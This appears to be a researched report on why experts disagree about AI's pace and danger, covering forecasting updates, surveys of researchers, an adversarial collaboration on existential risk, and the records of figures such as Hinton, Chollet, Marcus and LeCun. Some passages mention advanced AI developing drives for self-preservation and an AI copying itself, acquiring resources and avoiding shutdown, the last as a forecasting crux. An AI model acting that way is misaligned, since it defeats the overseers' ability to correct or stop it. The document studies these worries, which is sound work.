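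Dates need even more care than probabilities, because the rule does not apply to medians. If a milestone has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, a rational forecaster will always put the median about six and a half years away. Her date therefore slips by a year for every year that the milestone fails to arrive, and it looks as if she keeps making excuses. Her probability that it will arrive by the end of 2030 does follow the rule. At the start of 2025 it is 47 per cent. A year later it is 100 per cent if the milestone has arrived and 41 per cent if it hasn't. Weighted by the 10 and 90 per cent chances of those outcomes, the average is still 47 per cent.

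New evidence can also make forecasters less certain about a date. The AI Futures Project told a reader it expected that another year of data would, on average, narrow its forecast of when the automated coder would arrive. But if progress looked slow, the group said, the remaining probability would spread over more years and it might become less confident.

Steady movement towards earlier dates is harder to explain by the passage of time, since it requires news that the forecaster did not expect. It could still be a run of surprises. FutureSearch's forecasters are not independent cases, because they all read about the same models and often read each other. A dozen of them moving together is little more evidence than one forecaster moving alone. There has been only one history of AI progress so far, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates changed direction during it, which counts against a simple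 failure to update that always ran the same way.

### Explaining a failed forecast

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts react to being wrong. He drew on roughly two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. For some questions, he asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each result should change their confidence in their own view. Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their confidence much less than their earlier answers implied they should.

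Tetlock catalogued the experts' reasons. Some said that they had been almost right, because the event nearly happened. Others said that only the timing was off. They also argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake, since erring in the other direction would have been worse. Any of these may be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts seldom applied the same reasoning to their successes, for instance by granting that they had been almost wrong.

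Believers in rapid AI progress can defend a missed forecast by saying that only the timing was wrong. When progress in 2025 fell short of its predictions, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress at 65 per cent of the expected pace would delay its scenario's takeoff to superintelligence to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also published the shortfall and gave later dates than before, so it was correcting its forecast as well as defending it. The defence would become an excuse if the date slipped repeatedly while the group's confidence in the scenario stayed the same.

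Sceptics about the pace of progress are more likely to say that the conditions were not met, because the test had leaked or did not resemble real work. This objection is legitimate from someone like Erdil, who argued before the results that scores are a poor guide. It is much less convincing from someone who treated low scores as proof of AI's limits and began objecting to the tests only when the scores rose.

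Nobody appears to have repeated Tetlock's comparison for AI, so it is unknown whether the two sides make such excuses equally often. In his data, the excuses had more to do with how people thought than with their politics. Those who explained most things by one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, defended their failures more than foxes did, who drew on many ideas. If the same is true of AI, the people who make the most excuses would be those with a single theory, such as that language models can only recombine text or that more computing power will solve everything.

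Superforecasters are the best available example of sceptics whose forecasts failed. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI's actual results less than half the probability that the experts did. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact almost twice as much as its experts had. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The 2022 and LEAP superforecasters may not be the same people, and forecasting tournaments select people who are willing to revise their views. Pundits who never give probabilities can't be proved wrong in this way, so they never have to explain a failed forecast.

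## Interviews and experiments on why experts disagree

Forecasts show how far apart experts are, but not why. Doubters may not know the arguments, for instance, or may not want the conclusions to be true. Researchers have looked for reasons by testing what experts know, interviewing them and trying to change their minds. This work concerns doubts about AI's danger or future pace, so it has little bearing on people who deny that today's systems can do skilled work.

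### Familiarity with safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about one in ten answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

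Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety research. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

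They also rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together. People who see AI as a controllable tool think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own and that someone can always turn them off. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents could agree with statements from both sets, and at least 20 per cent did, since 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

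Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, although familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (a correlation of −0.23). The difference was larger on whether we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we can, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI's danger may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

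The survey cannot establish that reading about AI safety makes people worry about AI, because the worry could come first. People who think the danger is remote have little reason to read about safety.

The safety researchers could also account for the whole correlation. There were at most about ten of them, but they rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was about two standard deviations higher, they would produce a correlation of roughly −0.23 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

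Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although far fewer knew the technical name for the argument. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that worry about AI comes from ignorance of engineering.

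Field also ran an experiment that could have provided better evidence. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about powerful technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, we might expect a larger effect. However, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

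Some respondents clearly understood what they had read and rejected it. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same reasoning applied to shrinking transistors would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which current physics breaks down.

### Company and academic researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, about whether AI will take over AI research and so accelerate its own progress. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and the rest worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

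Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But in 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

The main disagreement was over whether steady improvements would be enough. Researchers at the companies mostly thought they would, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even people often cannot recognise such ideas in advance, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. The counts are rough because Field identified the themes alone and used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions.

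Company researchers may be more confident because they have seen more. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember what the systems were like two and four years earlier, and which objections from that time turned out to be false. If so, insiders' confidence and outsiders' doubt are both reasonable, because the two groups have different evidence. But one company researcher based their own planning on METR's graph of task lengths, which is public. The researcher may have chosen a public example because they could not discuss anything secret.

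Another possible explanation is money. Sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. But academics face pressures in the opposite direction. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics fear losing funding. Incentives could therefore make academics too doubtful as well as making company researchers too confident.

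The divide may also exist because believers choose to work at the companies, as several company participants suggested. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 academics see a clear path to automated research. If 10 per cent of those 200 join a company but only 2 per cent of the other 800 do, the companies gain 20 believers and 16 doubters. Then 56 per cent of the company researchers see a clear path, compared with 19 per cent of those still at universities, although nobody has changed their mind.

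Separating these explanations would require questioning researchers before and after they change jobs. If selection is the cause, the people who join companies will already be unusually confident. If access is the cause, their confidence will rise after they join, and outsiders will catch up once the companies release the systems. A financial motive would be more likely if confidence fell when people left and sold their shares. The four former employees in this study had mixed views, but they were questioned only once, and people who had come to doubt the companies may have been more likely to leave.

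### Eight weeks of discussion

The most thorough attempt to change experts' minds about AI's danger was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence should settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the results. (This is Josh Rosenberg, not the Louis Rosenberg who wrote about AI denial.)

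The participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The organisers chose the 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, from people in the institute's 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give a figure above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

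Participants debated on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view. The sceptics also received a reading list on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
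| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The table leaves out one sceptic whose estimate rose only because of a typing error in the first answer.

A lack of understanding does not seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. However, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's point that human survival would also require many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer, but 80 hours is far more time than most people who argue about AI spend on their opponents'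 case.

### Were both sides equally unmoved?

The concerned group's median fell by 5 percentage points, while the sceptics' rose by only 0.02. The changes were closer in size when measured in odds, which are a fairer measure for estimates near zero. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

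Even these changes were not all due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited what sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. Their mean estimate fell slightly, although their median rose.

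The two groups were therefore about equally hard to persuade. If that means sceptics about AI's danger are immune to evidence, then so are people who fear a catastrophe. Accusing only the sceptics would require a further reason, such as proof that the concerned group had better arguments.

The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the participants were probably harder to persuade than most experts. Such projects also commonly end without either side winning the other over. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

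The two groups also made some similar long-term forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very poor, while the concerned group gave 40 per cent.

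Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this partly to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that many species disappeared after a more intelligent one arrived.

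### The evidence that each side said would matter

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. For each, they estimated how likely an event was to happen by 2030 and how high they would then put the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

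A good crux is an event that is fairly likely to happen and would matter if it did. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic said this finding would raise her estimate of the risk from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave it only a 1 per cent chance. The median concerned participant thought it 25 per cent likely, and would lower her estimate only slightly if it did not happen.

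On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. They did not ask how participants would respond to several surprising events together, and a combination could matter much more.

The sceptics' low starting estimates limit how much any single crux could be expected to change their minds. A rational forecaster's estimate already reflects what she expects to think later, so if she is at 0.1 per cent, she can see at most a 10 per cent chance of later being at 1 per cent or above. She could still respond strongly to a striking result, as the median sceptic had said that METR's finding would raise her estimate tenfold.

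Many of the topics that dominate arguments about AI were irrelevant to how the median person in either group judged the danger. These included whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps by itself by 2030, and whether American economic growth would average more than 4 per cent a year. Someone who still doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe as chatbots improve may be responding to the evidence as she said she would.

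Each group was unusually sensitive to the views of its own peers. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1 per cent if superforecasters as a group changed their minds, and at 0.02 per cent if they did not. The concerned group's median would be 6 per cent if leading AI alignment researchers changed their minds, and about 32 per cent if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take their peers' change of view as a sign of important new information than that they would follow it out of loyalty.

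In 2025 METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, used the same kind of question in a pilot with 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. The question was about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it.

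The experts' median estimate of the chance of such an acceleration was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8. Participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, so the gap fell from 12 points to 2.5. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, who had been more sceptical about the pace of progress. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI succeeding on a test with day-long tasks, because many participants already expected it.

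The experts and superforecasters disagreed, however, about danger. In the pilot, both groups estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. Before assuming any acceleration, the experts gave each event a median chance above 18 per cent, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a large acceleration, so the gap remained.

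With only 18 participants, a few unusual answers could change these medians. Participants were also predicting what they would think, and the political experts in Tetlock's study changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied. Researchers could check the predictions by questioning the same participants again if AI does outperform people on such projects.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

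Non-experts can change their minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the study and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered Greg Kestin's questions and objections for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

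About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both polls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent before the talk to 56.9 per cent after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered |
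|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already far more worried than AI researchers are. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how other people would react.

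People who already knew the arguments changed their views least, as one would expect if they had already taken them into account. Familiarity with the arguments had no clear link with estimates of risk before the talk, but afterwards the people who knew most gave lower estimates than the newcomers. This is the opposite of what Field's survey found, and it suggests that the link between knowledge and concern depends on whom researchers ask.

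People who thought the risk was low before the talk were not clearly more or less likely to change their answers than people who thought it was high, though the audience was small and unusual.

### Motivated reasoning and the backfire effect

Many accounts of AI denial, including Louis Rosenberg's, rely on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. One form is identity-protective thinking, in which people defend a belief because it marks them as members of a group. Being well informed may not prevent this. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave more than a thousand Americans a table of invented results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When it was about gun control, they did much better if the right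 answer suited their politics. Replication attempts have had mixed results on whether numerical skill makes this bias worse.

If experts on AI reason in this way, their knowledge could help them defend whatever their colleagues believe. But Ben Tappin and other psychologists have pointed out a problem with such experiments, which is that members of rival groups differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true. A person who distrusts a surprising result because it conflicts with what she already knows can give the same answer as one who dislikes the result. The models of rational polarisation show that people can interpret evidence differently even when they don't want a particular conclusion to be true.

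The backfire effect is the stronger claim that evidence against a belief can make people hold it more firmly. In a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable case of it. Most people moved at least a little towards the facts.

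Evidence can change even beliefs that are thought to be fixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which people talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. The system answered their particular reasons with facts, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The paper also reports that this works when people think they are talking to a human. Some people who seem immune to evidence may therefore never have seen evidence that addressed their own reasons.

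The AI studies show no sign of a backfire effect. After weeks of hearing the case for danger, five sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had raised their estimates and four had lowered them. At Harvard, 6 of 89 people became less worried, and Kestin's objections may have persuaded some of them. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for the views of sceptics who see a 30 per cent chance of disaster within a thousand years. Several of them called even a 1 per cent risk worryingly high.

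Subtler forms of motivated reasoning are harder to rule out. A person may assume that the world changes slowly because the idea is reassuring, then reason soundly from there. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* raises the possibility that such motives kept both groups from converging.

A commenter on that post argued that the concerned side has more reason to be biased. AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, the commenter reasoned, while a superforecaster has little at stake in raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Sceptics can have a stake too, especially if they have built a reputation on doubting AI.

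To find out whether one side is more biased, researchers would have to give both sides evidence of known strength and measure how much each changes its views. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) takes this approach to politics. Its two studies, with 6,181 Americans, treated rigidity as a failure to update on evidence and tested, against rival hypotheses, the claim that it is more common on the right. There appears to be no comparable study of views about AI.

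Such an experiment would be easier to run on what AI can do today than on whether it will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A conspiracy theory usually concerns something that has already happened, so a patient opponent can look up the facts that contradict it. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had to rely on analogies, theoretical arguments and forecasts instead, and each side had reasons to doubt the other's.

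## Public figures and the media debate

People who complain about hardened sceptics usually have a few famous researchers in mind. These researchers are a poor sample of the profession, but they have made claims in public for years, so anyone can compare what they said with what happened and with what they said afterwards.

### How to read a public record

A fair reading needs four things:

1. **The dated claim**, with any conditions the person attached to it.
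2. **What they said would prove it wrong**, if they said anything.
3. **What then happened.**
4. **What they said next** about that claim, as opposed to AI in general.

When a claim fails in some case, a person may keep it, narrow it to exclude that case, or make a new claim about something else. Narrowing is a normal part of learning, and it is honest if the person admits that the wider claim failed. A new claim may well be true, but it doesn't support the old one.

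Geoffrey Hinton, an AI enthusiast, also narrowed a claim. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He admitted the mistake, which counts in his favour, but Tetlock also lists "only the timing was off" as an excuse.

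### Four researchers who changed their minds

Hinton's better-known change of mind was about when AI would surpass people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In May 2023, when he left Google, he said he no longer believed that and estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. One reason was a new result, that language models could explain why a joke was funny. Another was a theoretical argument rather than a new result. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging their weights, whereas people have to explain what they know in words.

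Hinton changed his mind about how fast AI would advance and how dangerous it would be, but he had never doubted that neural networks would work. In December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. In a BBC interview in January 2026 he was still warning that people did not take the dangers seriously enough.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also became alarmed in 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. He has written that he already knew the arguments about catastrophic risk but had not taken them seriously enough, partly because it is uncomfortable to believe that one's own work is harmful. This is a rare first-hand report of motivated reasoning, which in his case led him to take the danger too lightly. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic over the past year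 because of his research on AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. He did not withdraw his warnings, but he had become more hopeful that the problem could be solved.

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about what programs could do without changing his view of thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

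In June 2022 Hofstadter made a similar argument about language in The Economist. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it replied that they typically eat toast and fruit. He concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse humanity soon. He had earlier decided that chess did not require thought after all, but he did not draw the same conclusion about language. He had not become an enthusiast, however, and in July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic objecting to people using AI to write for them.

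François Chollet is the clearest case because he had built a test, a set of visual puzzles published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1. Most people find the puzzles easy, and a program cannot solve them by memorising examples. In June 2024 he helped to launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving them, and argued that larger language models would not do so. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. That December, OpenAI's o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power.

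Chollet announced the result himself. He called it a surprising and important step and said that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, and that he would be convinced AGI had arrived when nobody could invent new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He expected o3 to score below 30 per cent on the next version of the test, and the released model got about 3 per cent. In 2025 he said that he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

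A third version followed in March 2026. Chollet had said in advance that his standard was whether such tests could still be made, so a perfect score on any one version would not meet it, though critics could see each new test as a change to that standard. Its weakness is that it has no deadline, so he could keep looking for harder puzzles indefinitely and would have to judge when to stop.

### Three sceptics who kept their view

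Gary Marcus argued in a March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that making neural networks larger would not make them reliable and that the field should combine them with symbolic methods. Much more capable systems followed, including GPT-4 a year later, so the title was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall. The article's claim about unreliability has held up better, since language models continued to invent facts for years afterwards.

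Marcus also did something that few people on either side have done, which was to name in advance what would count against him. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage three of these five things:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
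- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not take the bet, but the list is still a usable test of Marcus's willingness to change his mind.

A later bet reveals less about him. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, Marcus's side comes out ahead on average when

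> 20,000 × (1 − p) > 2,000 × p

which is true whenever p is below about 91 per cent. Even someone fairly confident that AI would succeed should have taken Marcus's side. Several of the tasks, such as a Nobel-level scientific discovery, are also beyond almost everyone alive.

In 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run ordinary computer code, which is a symbolic tool. He seems to have narrowed his doubts from deep learning in general to deep learning on its own, though he did not invent this distinction after the fact, since he had recommended combining deep learning with symbolic tools in 2022. He kept his main claim and gave it a date at the end of 2025, when he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

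LeCun is sceptical only of language models. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not by predicting text. In January 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He thought no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object. He kept the general claim, arguing in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. That comparison may be sound, but it doesn't explain why his prediction about the table was wrong.

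In 2023 LeCun also gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. If each has a chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, then

> chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an irreversible error, the chance that an answer is still correct is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 after 10,000, so long answers should almost always fail. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from errors. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better the longer it works. Reasoning models like o3 do this to some extent, and they gain accuracy from writing thousands of tokens before they answer.

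LeCun stood by his conclusion. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use present-style language models as the central part of an AI system. That forecast can be checked by early 2030. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that such models were a dead end for superintelligence. By then he was building a company around a different approach, which gives him a financial interest in being right. OpenAI's staff have the opposite interest.

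Emily Bender's record is harder to judge because her central claim is partly a definition. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and starts to impersonate one of them. They argued that the octopus would be found out if the other islander was being chased by a bear and asked how to defend herself with some sticks. GPT-2 answered a similar request from them with nonsense, but today's chatbots give sensible advice.

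The illustration failed, but the paper's main claim was that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which Bender and Koller define as the link between words and what speakers intend by them. A model's advice about bears cannot refute that claim. Companies have also since trained their models on images and on people's ratings of answers, so the models no longer fit the paper's conditions exactly. Bender's 2026 reply to Louis Rosenberg is mostly about harm and power. The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper had already raised many of those objections, so they are not a retreat from a lost argument.

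Newton's charge that sceptics are immune to evidence fits these three to different degrees. Marcus and LeCun kept their main claims after some of their arguments or examples failed, as a hardened sceptic would, but Hinton did the same with radiology. Marcus and LeCun have also made forecasts whose deadlines have not passed, so it is too early to say that they ignore their own standards. Bender has made few claims that a future result could count against.

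### Why changes of mind make news

These seven cases cannot show how often sceptics change their minds. Four were chosen because they changed their minds and three because they didn't, so the proportion reflects the selection. Measuring the rate would require a list of everyone who doubted a given claim on a given date, whether or not they became famous for it.

Press coverage is no better guide, because journalists usually find a change of mind more newsworthy than an unchanged view. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 of 1,000 sceptics change their minds in a year. Each of them is the subject of five articles, while the other 950 average one article for every ten people. That makes 250 articles about converts and 95 about the rest, so 72 per cent of the articles would be about people who had changed their minds, although only 5 per cent of the sceptics had done so.

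Breaking with one's employer also draws attention to a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that his warning got 142 million views on X alone, although senior figures, including Anthropic's chief executive, had been saying similar things for years. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed in his job, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10 per cent. The resignation added little to what was known about expert opinion.

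### A survey of more than 4,000 researchers

Judging whether a group gets too much attention requires knowing what the whole field thinks. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to find out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a large online archive since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them to take part in June and July 2024.

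The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis uses 4,260 complete responses, from 4.3 per cent of those invited. This sample is larger than that of any ESPAI wave, but it includes a smaller share of the people invited. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that they answered before reasoning models appeared.

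In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The question did not define AGI or mention a date, so these figures cannot show who expects it soon. Still, with about a quarter of respondents disagreeing, doubt that AGI is inevitable was hardly a fringe view in 2024. Fewer than 1 per cent agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent in a 2023 survey of the British public.

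The researchers also answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 per cent that mentioned hype. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent. The figure for existential risk is low partly because the team counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) separately. Together, the five categories cover at most 12 per cent of the answers, since one answer could fall into several categories.

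A person's greatest worry also does not show how large they think other risks are. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 may worry more about fraud next year. This result can therefore be consistent with ESPAI, in which about half of respondents in 2024 put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues believe that a few powerful voices misrepresent the field, and in an earlier version, which Tech Brew quotes, they wrote that researchers' views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Their survey is sometimes taken as proof of this, but they assumed it from the start and did not count who appears in the news. They tested the hypothesis that researchers' opinions would differ markedly from the public's. The two groups did differ markedly on benefits but largely agreed on harms, and both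 chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

### Measuring who is over-heard

Whether a group gets too much attention is a question about a ratio:

> over-representation = share of coverage ÷ share of the field

A value of 1 means that a group gets attention in proportion to its size. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Claim that the group doubts | Share of the field | Share of quotations | Ratio |
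|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can do useful skilled work | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| AGI will arrive within ten years | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

In this hypothetical field, Mounk would be right that people who deny AI's present abilities get too much space, but deBoer would also be right that doubts about its future get too little.

Sceptics' share of researchers is as hard to measure as their share of media coverage. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, anywhere from about 15 to more than 50 per cent of researchers counted as sceptics about full automation, depending on the wording of the question. If sceptics received 20 per cent of the coverage, the ratio of their share of coverage to their share of researchers could be anywhere from 1.3 to below 0.4.

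Researchers have calculated a similar ratio for academics' industry ties, but not for their opinions. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in each of Britain and the United States by September 2019. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the mentions, a ratio of about 4, compared with 0.4 for the rest. An academic with industry ties therefore received, on average, more than nine times as many mentions as one without. Over half of the academics in each country had no mentions.

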